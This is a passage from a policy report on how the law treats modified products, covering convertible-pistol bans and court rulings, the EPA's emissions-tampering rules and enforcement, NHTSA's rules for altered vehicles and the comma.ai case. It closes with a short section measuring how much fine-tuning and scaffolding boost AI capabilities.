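The objection is weak against California's wording, which covers one specific feature and excludes other mechanisms, so a dealer can tell from the model whether the law applies. The shotgun comparison works better as a warning about the principle, because many products can be altered into something illegal and "easily" has no natural boundary. California set a boundary by describing one design, so the law will miss any other design for which someone later develops an equally simple device.

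New York's law is more exposed to the objection. It covers any semi-automatic pistol that someone can readily alter by hand or with common household tools so that it can become a machine gun, according to Vielkind (2026), in *Gun groups sue over NY law*. Because the wording names no mechanism, it could cover new devices, but makers have to guess how officials will apply it. Glock complains of the same uncertainty in Connecticut, where it argued that the state's ban should not cover its pistols and was unconstitutionally vague if it did, as Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Ban On 'Convertible Pistols' Is Too Vague* reports. The company also said that it had asked state officials whether certain pistols were illegal and received no clear answer, according to Keller (2026), in *Glock Says Conn. Wouldn't Clarify Convertible Pistol Sale Ban*.

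A maker who could get a binding answer about a particular pistol would have much less reason to call a broad definition vague. The FAA's tables of classified examples ease the same problem for aircraft.

### The laws in court

By late 2026, courts had ruled on requests to block three of the four state laws.

| State | What the law bans | Start | Position in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Dealers' sales of pistols with the named feature | 1 July 2026 | Judge refused to suspend it on 9 July 2026; federal suit continued |
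| New York | Sales of semi-automatic pistols that are readily altered | Adopted May 2026 | Gun groups sued; the governor said she would fight the suit |
| Connecticut | Import, advertising and sale of newly made convertible pistols | Due 1 October 2026 | Blocked on 30 September 2026 while the case continues |
| Maryland | Manufacture, sale, purchase and receipt of convertible pistols | 1 January 2027 | Judge refused to block it in September 2026 |

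California's law has so far survived for procedural reasons. The National Rifle Association and two other groups sued after Newsom signed it but later dropped the case, according to the Office of Assemblymember Jesse Gabriel's *Landmark Legislation Closing DIY Machine Gun Loophole Goes Into Effect*. The federal Justice Department sued on the day the ban began and asked for an order suspending it, which Judge Monica Ramirez Almadani refused. Legal Newsline's *Judge nixes Trump DOJ’s bid for quick block on California ‘Glock Ban’* reports that she doubted the department could use the statute it had invoked, which California says Congress intended for police misconduct. She did not decide whether the ban violates the Second Amendment.

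In Connecticut, Judge Kari Dooley did reach that question and found the law likely unconstitutional. The state had pointed to "proving laws" from the country's early years, which set specifications for firearms or required inspection before sale. These were about as close as eighteenth-century gun law came to design approval. Connecticut Public's *Judge pauses CT ban on the sale of guns* (2026) reports that Dooley did not think the proving laws were enough to justify the statute, even if she treated it as a regulation of machine guns.

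Dooley also objected to the starting date, writing that the state had not explained why a pistol made on 30 September needed no safety regulation while the same pistol made a day later was dangerous enough to restrict (Hutchison, 2026, *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho*). This is unconvincing as a point about product regulation. Rules for new products normally start on some date and exempt what people already own, as ATF did in 1982 and as the FAA does whenever it lets an old design keep its old rules. But under *Bruen* the state has to justify its law from history, and the practical reasons for phasing in a design standard count for little.

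In Maryland, by contrast, Judge Richard Bennett refused to block a law that, unlike Connecticut's, covers buyers as well as sellers, though it lets people keep the pistols they have, according to CBS News' *Maryland's attorney general praises court ruling keeping state's "Glock ban" in effect*. Both rulings are preliminary, and neither binds the other court.

A Supreme Court case about rifles may affect whether states can ban pistols that are easy to convert. On 3 December 2026 the justices heard challenges to bans on AR-15-style rifles in Illinois and Connecticut, and appeared closely divided, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Supreme Court Appears Divided Over State Bans on AR-15 Rifles* (2026). The challengers say that a state cannot ban a weapon that millions of people lawfully own, an argument that would apply at least as well to Glock pistols. Justice Barrett asked whether states could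 impose heavy restrictions without an outright ban. If the Court allows restrictions but not bans, California will have to persuade judges that AB 1127 regulates how Glock builds its pistols rather than banning their sale.

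## Vehicle emissions: the tampering ban and tested aftermarket parts

Firearms law gives nobody a way to get a conversion device approved. American emissions law also bans parts that disable a safeguard, but it leaves room for parts that change an engine while keeping it within its pollution limits. The vehicle itself starts with an approval rather like an aircraft's. A manufacturer may sell a new model only if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has issued a certificate of conformity for it, after reviewing tests and a description of its emission controls. (Vehicle safety comes under separate federal rules.)

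### Two prohibitions

Section 203(a)(3) of the Clean Air Act, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, bans tampering and defeat devices. Tampering means removing or disabling an emission control. Once a vehicle has reached its buyer, the ban applies to anyone who does this knowingly. A defeat device is a part with "a principal effect" of bypassing or disabling an emission control. The ban covers anyone who makes, sells, offers for sale or installs such a part and who knows or should know that people are buying or using it for that purpose.

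This wording is broader than the federal rule on machine-gun parts, which covers a single part only if its maker designed it "solely and exclusively" for conversion. A device that adds power can be a defeat device even if the buyer only wants power. The drawback is that somebody has to decide which of a part's effects are principal.

Emission controls include software. A modern engine's computer sets the timing of fuel injection, which partly determines how much pollution forms, and manages the filters and catalysts that clean the exhaust. The most common defeat devices are software files called tunes and the hardware that loads them, according to EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020). A "delete tune" lets a truck run without its filters and catalysts. It also overrides the onboard diagnostic system, which monitors the emission controls and would otherwise turn on the "check engine"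 light.

Before 1990 the Act did not ban the parts, and its ban on tampering after a sale covered only manufacturers, dealers, repair businesses and fleet operators, so owners could remove the controls from their own cars without violating the Act. Congress then extended the tampering ban to "any person" and added an exception for repairs. A mechanic may disconnect a control to fix it, or to reach something else, provided that the control works properly afterwards. The repair does not have to use the original manufacturer's parts.

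### Showing that a part meets the limits

EPA does not examine most aftermarket parts before they go on sale. Since 1974 it has generally taken no action against people who had a "reasonable basis" for concluding that a change would not make emissions worse. Bodine's *EPA Tampering Policy* (2020), a memorandum by the agency's head of enforcement at the time, lists six kinds of evidence that usually suffice:

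- The work restores the vehicle to its certified design.
- Tests show that a replacement exhaust-treatment system, on a vehicle past its emissions warranty, keeps the vehicle within its limits for at least half its official useful life.
- The work adds an exhaust-treatment system to a vehicle that never had one.
- Tests show that the altered vehicle will meet its limits for its full useful life.
- EPA has certified the part under a voluntary programme.
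- California has exempted the part.

A company that sells a part to improve performance cannot claim to be restoring the certified design. It needs a certificate, an exemption or its own tests. To rely on tests, it has to do the following:

1. Choose a test vehicle that represents the worst case among all the models the part is meant to fit.
2. Install the part and run the tests that the original manufacturer ran to get the vehicle certified.
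3. Show that the vehicle will stay within its limits as it ages. The company may speed up the ageing in a laboratory if EPA accepts that method for new vehicles.
4. Make sure that the vehicle would behave the same way on the road as in the test.
5. Complete the paperwork before selling anything, and market the part only for the models that the test vehicle represents.

The fourth step guards against software that recognises a test, the trick for which Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017.

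Aviation's changed product rule starts from the latest standards when a change is significant. EPA instead holds an altered vehicle to the limits on its own emissions label, so an old truck does not have to meet today's rules. Someone who relies on emissions tests to justify a modification may increase the vehicle's pollution somewhat, as long as it stays within those limits.

Also unlike in aviation, EPA does not approve this evidence in advance and reviews it only if it investigates. The seller may not use the evidence to advertise the part as EPA-approved. This approach costs the government little and lets an honest company start selling quickly, but EPA may never see the tests behind a part, or learn that nobody did any. The policy also does not bind the agency, and it excludes anything that affects the diagnostic system. EPA may take enforcement action over such parts regardless of their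 effect on emissions.

California's system is closer to a supplemental type certificate. *Freedom to Fix* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that a part functionally identical to the original needs no approval. For any other add-on or modified part, the maker must apply to the California Air Resources Board (CARB) before anyone sells, advertises or installs it in the state. The maker must show, through tests or engineering analysis, that the part will not push the vehicle over its certified limits or impair its diagnostics. If CARB agrees, it issues an Executive Order exempting the part for particular vehicle models. A state spokesperson put the average wait at 90 days.

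EPA accepts these orders as evidence nationwide, even those that have lapsed only because of age, so a company can use one approval in every state. Federal settlements also rely on the orders. In its 2019 settlement, Performance Diesel, which sold engine software, agreed to test its products to CARB's requirements before selling them.

### Half a million trucks

In a 2020 report, EPA estimated that people removed the emission controls from 557,478 diesel pickups weighing between 8,500 and 14,000 pounds fully loaded between 2009 and 2019. That was about 15 percent of the diesel pickups in this weight range that originally had these controls.

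EPA's staff counted sales of delete tunes, using records that investigators had obtained from companies. They assumed that each sale meant one altered truck, because sellers generally lock a tune to one vehicle at a time. Some records came from distributors, which handle only part of a product's sales. For those, the staff used the number of other sellers to guess whether the distributor accounted for 25, 50 or 75 percent of the total, then scaled up the count. Confirmed sales came to 352,109, so more than a third of the estimate comes from these guesses.

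They then calculated the extra pollution:

excess emissions = trucks × remaining miles × (emissions per mile without controls − emissions per mile with them)

In tests, trucks without any emissions controls produced 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxides (NOx) as intact ones, and 15 to 40 times as much soot and other fine particles. Where the staff had no test results, they used a much smaller difference, taken from official certification figures. They concluded that the altered trucks would emit an extra 570,000 tons of NOx over their remaining lives, equivalent to adding more than 9 million intact trucks to the roads, or about 17 for each altered truck.

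The estimate could be too high or too low. Some buyers may never have installed the tune, and a truck with two tunes from different sellers counts twice. The 15 percent figure also compares sales up to 2019 with trucks registered in 2016, which probably overstates the share a little. But the staff left out 12 product lines for which they had no sales data, and every truck whose owner changed the software but kept the filters. EPA's tests showed that changing the software alone can triple NOx emissions. Nobody outside the agency can check the count because the sales records are confidential.

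EPA also warned that this tally came from its own investigations and was not a national estimate. A presenter on an EPA (2023) podcast said "no one really knows" how common tampering is, and the rate could be as high as 40 percent of all diesel trucks. The extent of tampering is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or more, but even the confirmed sales far exceed what racing could explain.

The usual excuse for tampering is that the vehicle is used for racing. EPA does not normally act against owners who can show that they use a converted vehicle only in competition, and many sellers label their products for competition use. According to EPA's *Aftermarket Defeat Devices and Tampering are Illegal and Undermine Vehicle Emissions Controls* (2020), most or all of the devices used on hundreds of thousands of pickups had been sold as "competition only".

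### Fining the sellers

EPA concentrates on companies that make, sell or routinely install defeat devices, because there are far fewer of them than truck owners. It made this a national priority for fiscal years 2020 to 2023. EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* reports 172 civil cases with penalties of $55.5 million, and 17 criminal cases that led to penalties of $5.6 million and a combined 54 months in prison.

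One of the largest cases was against Rudy's Performance Parts, a North Carolina company. EPA's *Rudy’s Performance Parts, Inc., and Aaron Rudolf Clean Air Act Settlement* states that the company and its owner, Aaron Rudolf, sold or installed more than 250,000 devices between 2014 and 2019. They agreed to pay a $7 million civil penalty. In a parallel criminal case, both pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the Clean Air Act. The company was fined $2.4 million, and Rudolf was fined $600,000 and put on probation for three years.

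These sums are large for a parts business but small for the number of devices. The legal maximum in 2020 was $4,819 for each device, which would have come to more than $1.2 billion for Rudy's. EPA's *Advanced Flow Engineering, Inc., Clean Air Act Settlement* describes an even lower rate for a Californian maker of exhaust parts:

| Company | Devices | Civil penalty | Penalty per device |
|---|---|---|---|
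| Rudy's | Over 250,000 | $7 million | Less than $28 |
| Advanced Flow Engineering | At least 63,000 | $250,000 | About $4 |
| Performance Diesel | At least 5,549 | $1.1 million | About $200 |

In all three cases, the government accepted less because the company could not afford more. By contrast, Rockwater, a haulage firm serving the oil and gas industry, and its successor agreed to pay a combined $4.3 million over about 30 trucks. Rockwater's staff had hidden the purchases by recording the devices as exhaust systems. The size of a penalty therefore depends heavily on the violator's assets, which a small seller can sometimes keep low. The government alleged that Punch It Performance, another tuning company, moved property and money to individuals after EPA told it to expect a case. Some of them had to sell personal assets to help pay the $850,000 penalty.

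Settlements work better at ending a company's sales. Rudy's had to destroy its stock and stop supporting the devices it had sold, and it was barred from ever transferring the designs. EPA expected the Advanced Flow settlement to keep about 12,000 devices a year off the market, but that assumes buyers would not go to another seller, and in 2020 the agency knew of 32 makers of delete tunes for heavy pickups alone.

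The settlements do little about devices already on the road. Rudy's had to notify the customers it knew of, but EPA's summary of the terms does not mention recovering the devices. The FAA can order a correction on every affected aircraft because each one's records show its modifications. Makers of tunes often have similar records, since a buyer typically has to supply the truck's identification number to unlock the software. But federal officials generally leave individual vehicles to the states, some of which prohibit people from driving, selling or registering a tampered one. State inspections catch tampering only if the inspector is honest and checks for it. Rockwater's managers took their altered trucks to state-approved inspection stations to get them falsely passed.

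### Is an online marketplace a seller?

If there are too many sellers to pursue individually, a government can take action against the website where they sell. The Justice Department (2023) tried this with eBay, where more than a million people and businesses list goods. *EBay wins dismissal of US lawsuit over sale of harmful products* (Stempel, 2024) reported that the complaint accused eBay of allowing the sale of more than 343,000 defeat devices, along with pesticides and paint strippers.

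Judge Orelia Merchant dismissed the case in 2024. She held that eBay did not "sell" the devices because a seller must possess an item or hold title to it, according to *eBay Isn't Liable for Merchants' Sales of Items That Violate Environmental Laws* on Eric Goldman's blog. The Act also bans "causing" a violation, but she found eBay too remote from its users' transactions to have caused one. She added that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, would shield eBay anyway. The government dropped its appeal in April 2025, according to Sidley's *EPA Drops Suit Against eBay* (2025).

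The claim failed on the Clean Air Act's own wording, under which eBay was not a seller. People often blame Section 230 for results like this, but removing its protection would not have changed that. The same judge found that eBay could count as a seller under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the law that applied to the paint strippers, so Congress could reach marketplaces by choosing broader words.

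The government did better against EZ Lynk, which made a device and phone app through which drivers could install other companies' delete tunes. EZ Lynk called its system a neutral tool, and a trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, revived it in *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025). Sidley's *Second Circuit Clarifies Scope of Communications Decency Act Immunity* (2025) reports that the court found the government had adequately alleged that EZ Lynk "directly and materially contributed to" the unlawful software. According to Proskauer's *Two Notable Tech Law Decisions That Closed Out the Summer*, the allegations, which the government still had to prove, included working with the tunes' creators and helping customers install the tunes through social media. Under the ruling, a platform that helps make an illegal file work cannot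 avoid a case merely because someone else supplied the file.

### The end of criminal cases

The tampering ban itself carries civil penalties. To bring criminal charges, prosecutors relied on another part of the Act, which makes it a crime to knowingly tamper with a required "monitoring device". Since deleting a truck's emission controls almost always means disabling its diagnostic system, prosecutors could treat most deletions as crimes.

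Tracy Coiteux, the owner of a vehicle repair shop, challenged this when she appealed her conviction in July 2025. Her lawyers argued that the Act does not list diagnostic software among the things "required to be maintained", so disabling it can only be a civil violation. According to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*, the argument persuaded Adam Gustafson, a senior environmental official at the Justice Department who had approved some of the pending charges himself.

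On 21 January 2026, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche ordered prosecutors to drop all pending criminal cases over vehicle emissions defeat devices and start no new ones. The order affected more than a dozen prosecutions and over 20 investigations. EPA's new head of enforcement also told his staff to stop criminal investigations. In a public statement, the Justice Department cited the efficient use of resources and "avoiding overcriminalization of federal environmental law" (Guillén 2026, *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions 'defeat devices'*). It promised to continue civil enforcement "when appropriate".

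EPA's career lawyers disagreed with the legal theory in an internal memo. They argued that the law requires owners and manufacturers to maintain the diagnostic software in several respects, because Congress wanted vehicles to meet the limits in everyday use and not just when sold. Their reading fits the purpose of the Act better. But courts tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so Coiteux's argument was not frivolous. The appeals court never decided the question, because the government dismissed her case first.

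The practical effect of the Justice Department's decision to stop pursuing criminal charges for tampering is uncertain. Criminal cases made up only about 9 percent of EPA's total in the 2020–2023 initiative, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026). Prosecutors have five years to bring charges, so a later administration could still prosecute current violations. They have also continued some cases by combining tampering with other offences, such as smuggling. However, prison was the only penalty that a seller without money could not escape, so losing it may weaken the ban more than the 9 percent figure suggests. It is also unclear whether civil cases will fill the gap. The same article reports staff cuts at the Justice Department and fewer civil referrals from EPA, and DieselNet's *US DOJ will no longer pursue criminal charges*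 (2026) noted that EPA's page on the initiative gave no details of enforcement in 2024 and 2025.

### The 2026 repair guidance

Two weeks after Blanche's order, EPA issued guidance on farm machinery confirming that people may take a diesel engine out of its certified configuration to repair it, as long as they restore that configuration before the engine returns to work. On 29 June, President Trump signed a memorandum on repairing road vehicles, *Lowering the Cost of Living by Promoting the Freedom to Fix*. It gave EPA 30 days to clarify what people may do to their own vehicles. It also directed the agency to speed up the testing of aftermarket parts and to consider giving low priority to civil cases against people who try in good faith to restore a vehicle to its original state.

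EPA responded on 1 July with two letters. In one, it told manufacturers that repairs are lawful if the vehicle is back in its certified configuration before it returns to the road, and reminded them that they must publish certain information about their emission systems. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter thought this added little to existing policy, and they were right, because Congress had written the repair exception into the Act in 1990.

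In the other letter, which may matter more, EPA agreed to treat certification by the Specialty Equipment Market Association (SEMA), a trade association for aftermarket companies, as ordinary proof that a part does not harm emissions. The White House wanted an alternative to California's process, which the memorandum described as slow, faulty and costly, and as handing federal decisions to a state when EPA relies on CARB. The memorandum did not account for EPA's existing voluntary programme for cars and light trucks. SEMA's role raises the same concern as the FAA's designees, because SEMA depends on the companies that sell the parts it certifies. EPA can still investigate a certified part, and California still requires its own approval for parts sold there.

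### Repairs and deletions

The case for the 2026 changes is strongest for repairs. Emission controls break down and cost money to maintain, and an owner with a failed filter may lose days of work. EPA's policy had long been to focus on companies, but an owner who made a mistake could still face a penalty of thousands of dollars, with only the agency's discretion as protection. Making it clear that such owners are unlikely to be penalized does not worsen air quality.

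Supporters also argue that prison is too harsh for this kind of offence. In November 2025 Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months for disabling emissions controls on diesel trucks. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, who had urged the pardon, called his prosecution politically motivated, but CBS News reported that she offered no evidence. Lake's work also did not count as a repair under EPA's guidance, because it did not return the trucks to their certified state.

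The pollution argument applies to exactly these cases. NOx helps form fine particles, which contribute to asthma attacks and to early deaths among people with heart and lung disease. The truck's owner saves on maintenance and may gain power, while the harm falls on whoever breathes the air. By EPA's estimate, one deleted truck does as much damage as 17 intact ones, so even a fairly small number of deleted trucks matters.

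The two arguments conflict mainly when the cheapest way to deal with a broken emissions control is to remove it. Cheaper replacement parts that work would reduce the incentive to remove controls without weakening the ban, so the quality of SEMA's testing matters. Stopping the sale of delete kits would still take enforcement. Several states have increased theirs over the past year, but a state can do little about an out-of-state seller who ships nationwide.

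## Vehicle safety: altered vehicles, unfinished vehicles and add-on driving systems

Under a 1966 US law, carmakers certify their own vehicles. No agency approves a design before sale, so vehicle safety law has no equivalent of EPA's certificate of conformity. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards for parts such as brakes, windscreen wipers and mirrors. The manufacturer decides whether its vehicle complies and attaches a permanent label to certify that it does. NHTSA crash-tests some vehicles, but a manufacturer need not crash-test a vehicle before certifying it.

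NHTSA notes that the standards cover only a fairly small part of a vehicle. The only rule for everything else is that it may not present an unreasonable risk to safety. If it does, NHTSA can require the company to recall and repair it. A feature that no standard covers can therefore go on sale without any review.

When someone other than the manufacturer changes a vehicle, the federal duty depends on when the change happens and who makes it:

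| Time of the change | Who makes it | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Before the vehicle is complete | Final-stage manufacturer | Certify the finished vehicle |
| After completion, before the first retail sale | Alterer | Check that the vehicle still complies and certify the changes |
| After the first retail sale | Workshop or other business | Not knowingly disable required safety equipment |
| After the first retail sale | Owner | None under federal law; state law may apply |

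### Disabling required safety equipment

The "make inoperative" rule, 49 U.S.C. 30122 (*Making safety devices and elements inoperative*, 2023), prohibits manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly disabling anything that a manufacturer installed to comply with a safety standard. The rule makes an exception if the business reasonably believes that nobody will use the vehicle while the equipment is disabled, apart from testing during a repair.

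A business that customises vehicles counts as a repair business even if nothing was broken, and the owner's request for the work is not a defence. NHTSA explained this in a 2002 letter to a firm that adapts vehicles for people with disabilities. The penalty at the time was $5,000 per violation, up to a total of $15 million. The business does not have to certify anything.

Owners may make changes to their own vehicles that repair shops may not. In an older letter, NHTSA told the maker of an add-on safety system that dealers and repair shops would break the law by installing it, because it conflicted with the lighting standard. Owners could install it themselves, as could fleet operators with their own workshops. Emissions law had a similar gap until 1990, when Congress extended the tampering ban to "any person".

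Letting owners disable safety equipment on their own vehicles makes some sense for seat belts, where the person who removes one bears most of the risk, but less for brakes, because other road users bear part of the risk and the car may later have another owner. NHTSA leaves such cases to the states.

The rule can also hinder useful changes. A driver with a disability may need a workshop to alter or remove required equipment, so in 2001 NHTSA exempted such work from parts of some standards. Under another exemption, described in NHTSA's *Make Inoperative Exemptions; Retrofit On-Off Switches for Air Bags*, a workshop may install an air bag switch only if the agency has approved that owner's request. The 2001 exemption relies on workshops to stay within written limits, since case-by-case approval is practical only when requests are rare.

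### Changing a new vehicle before its sale

A business that changes a finished vehicle before its first retail sale has a heavier duty. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for persons who alter certified vehicles* calls this business an alterer. The alterer must determine whether the changed vehicle still conforms to the standards and take legal responsibility for certifying its changes. It leaves the original label on and adds its own, so a buyer can see that a second company has worked on the vehicle.

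Under the definition reproduced by FindLaw, minor finishing, such as painting, and "readily attachable" parts, such as mirrors or wheels, don't count as alterations. This is simpler to apply than aviation's test of whether a change has an appreciable effect on airworthiness, but ease of attachment is a poor guide to danger, because a part that takes a minute to plug in can interfere with the brakes.

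Businesses that alter vehicles can avoid certifying their work by waiting until after the first sale. In its 2005 rule on vehicles built in stages (Federal Register, 2005), NHTSA described alterers who waited until the customer had taken possession before making changes that broke a standard. NHTSA could fine them for knowingly disabling required equipment but could not make them recall the vehicles to fix their work. Aviation avoids this problem because a major change needs approval at any point in an aircraft's life.

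### An ambulance built on another company's chassis

Ambulances, small school buses and many work trucks start as incomplete vehicles. One company builds a chassis with an engine, steering and brakes, and another adds the body. The first company cannot certify a vehicle that is not finished, and the second may know little about how the chassis meets the standards.

Federal rules require the manufacturer of an unfinished vehicle to supply an incomplete vehicle document. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Vehicles Manufactured in Two or More Stages*, the document must identify the vehicle, state its weight limits and list the types of vehicle that others may make from it. It must also include one of three statements about compliance for each standard that applies. Navistar's *Incomplete Vehicle Document* (2021) for its chassis-cab trucks is ten pages long, and its cover warns people not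 to remove the document until the completed vehicle has been certified.

Suppose an ambulance builder buys a van chassis with a finished cab and nothing behind it. The chassis maker states that the completed vehicle will comply with the windscreen wiper requirements if nobody alters the wiper components. The builder leaves them alone, so it can rely on that statement.

The statement about brakes comes with conditions because the ambulance body adds weight. In the regulation's example, which is for air brakes, the finished vehicle will comply if it stays within each axle's weight rating, its centre of gravity when fully loaded is no more than nine feet above the ground, and nobody alters the brakes. The statement for a van's hydraulic brakes could have similar conditions.

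Suppose the document allows 14,000 pounds for the whole vehicle and 9,500 pounds on the rear axle. With its crew, patient and equipment, the ambulance weighs 13,600 pounds, which is within the total limit, but its rear axle carries 9,800 pounds, which is 300 pounds too much. The builder can therefore no longer rely on the chassis maker's statement about the brakes. It can move some heavy equipment forward or do its own engineering work to show that the brakes still comply.

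For other standards, the chassis maker states that it cannot determine compliance and makes no promise about it. Crash protection in the patient compartment might be one example, because the chassis maker did not design that compartment. The ambulance builder has to establish compliance itself.

If another firm lengthens the chassis before the ambulance builder receives it, that firm must pass on the document with an addendum correcting any statement its work has made wrong. The ambulance builder then certifies the finished vehicle. It may use the standards in force on any date between the manufacture of the chassis and the completion of the ambulance, so the vehicle need not meet a new standard that takes effect during the work.

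An ambulance builder receives a list of the changes that would undermine the original evidence. Chassis makers can write this list because they expect someone else to finish the vehicle and can predict roughly what that builder will make. Aviation modifiers are not entitled to similar help, and an outside firm that wants a supplemental type certificate may have to buy the manufacturer's data or reconstruct it.

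### Small builders and recalls

Relying on the chassis maker's compliance statements is called pass-through certification. It matters most for standards that NHTSA enforces with crash tests, which a small builder cannot afford to run on every design. In 1987 NHTSA extended a crash standard for steering columns to somewhat heavier vehicles, including some that manufacturers typically built in stages. A trade association for truck equipment companies sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court held that the rule was impracticable for builders who could not pass a certification through. At the time, the chassis-cab was the only kind of chassis that came with a certification they could use.

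The 2005 rule extended pass-through certification to all incomplete vehicles and let small builders and alterers apply for temporary exemptions from crash-test requirements. They also get an extra year to meet most new standards, partly because chassis makers often supplied the necessary information only shortly before a standard took effect, or afterwards.

NHTSA had tried to negotiate the rule with the industry. The most contentious issue was whether to excuse builders from some standards for vehicles they made in small numbers, but the companies also disagreed about who should be responsible for the finished vehicle. Two truck makers, International and Freightliner, argued that they could not list or prohibit everything a later company might do. They wanted each company to be responsible for its own parts and for the accuracy of what it had written. They had a good point, but dividing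 responsibility this way does not settle what happens when two companies blame each other for the same defect.

NHTSA proposed to choose the company best placed to carry out a recall whenever the companies disagreed. Chassis makers opposed this, builders supported it, and the agency dropped the idea. The final-stage manufacturer therefore kept ultimate responsibility, although NHTSA noted that chassis makers nearly always carried out recalls for their own faults. This arrangement can be hard on a small builder, but it allows an unsafe vehicle, such as an ambulance, to be recalled before the companies settle who is at fault.

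### The Comma One

An ambulance builder changes features that safety standards already cover. In September 2016 the start-up comma.ai instead announced a device, the Comma One, that would use software to improve a car's driving abilities, much as scaffolding adds abilities to an AI model. Its founder, George Hotz, known as the first person to jailbreak an iPhone, planned to sell it for $999 by the end of the year.

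George Hotz's device was meant for recent Honda Civics that could already keep to their lane and adjust their speed to the traffic ahead. According to *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel* (Tatarevic, 2016), it would connect through the car's diagnostic port and send commands over the car's internal network. Hotz was not working with Honda to check for unintended effects.

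Comma.ai argued that its product only did the same job as Honda's system, but better, and should therefore be legal wherever Honda's was. It promised that the driver could regain full control by pressing a pedal or the cancel button, and that the device would keep its commands within the same limits as Honda's system (reproduced in Crowe, 2016, *Comma.ai Cancels Comma One Semi-Autonomous Driving Kit*).

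NHTSA wrote to Hotz on 27 October 2016 that it was concerned the product would endanger customers and other road users, and urged him to delay sales until he could ensure it was safe. The agency wrote that asserting the driver remained responsible was not enough, because some drivers were very likely to use the product beyond its intended purpose. Better lane-keeping may tempt a driver to stop watching the road, and comparing the product's functions with the Honda system's does not address that risk.

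A special order came with the letter, which meant that Hotz had to answer 15 questions under oath by 10 November or risk a fine of $21,000 a day. Several were about matters a company should know before selling such a device:

- On what roads, at what speeds and in what weather was it safe, and what testing supported the answer?
- What would it do if someone plugged it into an unsupported car?
- Had the company analysed whether the device would affect the car's compliance with federal safety standards?
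- Did it block or replace the rear-view mirror, which has its own standard?

NHTSA did not need the power to approve products in order to question comma.ai, because it treated the company as a manufacturer of motor vehicle equipment. Such manufacturers must answer NHTSA's orders for information and recall defective products. That September, NHTSA (2016) had also published a bulletin stating its view that a weakness in automated safety technology is a defect if it poses an unreasonable risk.

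Hotz cancelled the Comma One the next day. NHTSA's spokesman said this was Hotz's own decision, according to Insurance Journal's *Entrepreneur Shuts Startup After U.S. Questions Safety of Self-Driving Kit* (2016). The Eno Center for Transportation also argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation* that the agency had only asked for evidence of safety, as it would from anyone else in the industry.

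Tatarevic thought Hotz could have answered everything in a day. Hotz probably could have supplied the installation instructions and sales dates that quickly, but the questions about testing were harder. He would have had to state under oath what the company had and had not tested, and the agency had warned that it could prohibit sales if it found the device defective. The order did not ban the Comma One, but a small company without good test evidence had reason to fear that its answers could lead to a ban.

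### Giving the software away

On 30 November 2016, about a month after the cancellation, comma.ai released the software for free as openpilot, along with plans for the Neo, a device to run it. Fortune (2016) reported that openpilot worked with certain Honda and Acura models and that the company had redesigned parts of the Neo to make it easier to build.

Hotz reasoned that NHTSA could recall only a product that somebody sold, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why Ex-Hacker George Hotz is Giving Away Self-Driving Software*. Webber (2016) reported in *American start-up Comma.ai releases open-source autonomous driving kit* that Hotz also compared publishing the plans to free speech.

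His legal theory is doubtful. NHTSA maintains that driver-assistance systems are themselves "motor vehicle equipment" under the 1966 Act, and a company that publishes such a system and urges people to install it looks much like a manufacturer.

In practice, though, giving the software away left NHTSA unable to deal with most of the problem. The agency could still send comma.ai questions, and the company could publish a corrected version. But a recall works by notifying owners, and nobody has a reliable list of people who downloaded free code and built their own device. The agency also could not act against owners who installed the device themselves, since the make-inoperative rule does not bind them. If a Neo replaced the rear-view mirror, a garage that removed the mirror for a customer could face a fine, but the customer could remove it at home without breaking the federal rule.

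NHTSA's letter quickly kept a product off the market without proof of a defect, but the agency never got an answer to its questions about testing. The company released the technology to the public anyway, without having had to show when it was safe. Publication had some advantages, since outsiders could inspect the code and building a Neo took more effort than buying a finished device. Fortune (2017) nevertheless described Hotz as turning public roads into his own laboratory. Comma.ai later went back to selling hardware that runs openpilot, which gives the agency a seller to deal with again.

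Driver-assistance systems still need no federal approval before sale. Since 2021 NHTSA has relied partly on an order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving these systems and more fully automated ones. It amended the order for the third time in April 2025, according to Foley & Lardner. In 2026 it proposed reducing the reporting burden for driver assistance (MacIntyre, *Auto Care Association Regulatory Update*, 2026). Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reported that Congress was considering legislation on automated vehicles, but that the prospects for a comprehensive federal framework were uncertain.

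Crash reports can reveal a danger that nobody found before sale, but only if a company learns of the crash and knows which software was driving. A carmaker can often learn both for its own system. If an owner has installed someone else's software, the carmaker may not know it was there, and the people who wrote it may never hear about the crash.

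## How much fine-tuning and scaffolding change an AI model

Comma.ai never had to show how much its software changed the way a Honda drove. For AI models, researchers have measured the effect of many additions such as fine-tuning and scaffolding, mostly by comparing scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with checkable answers. Some additions made no difference, while others helped as much as a twentyfold increase in training would have. The effect depends on the model, the task and how much of the same work the original developer had already done.

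### Gains expressed as training compute

Ten extra points on a maths benchmark and ten extra points on a quiz are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, dealt with this by asking how much more training compute an unmodified model would need to reach the same score:

compute-equivalent gain = compute needed without the enhancement ÷ compute used with it

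Toolformer is a fairly small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of maths, facts and dates. On those tests, the fine-tuning therefore helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have, though it used only about 0.1 percent of the compute spent on the original training.

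| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on maths, facts and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
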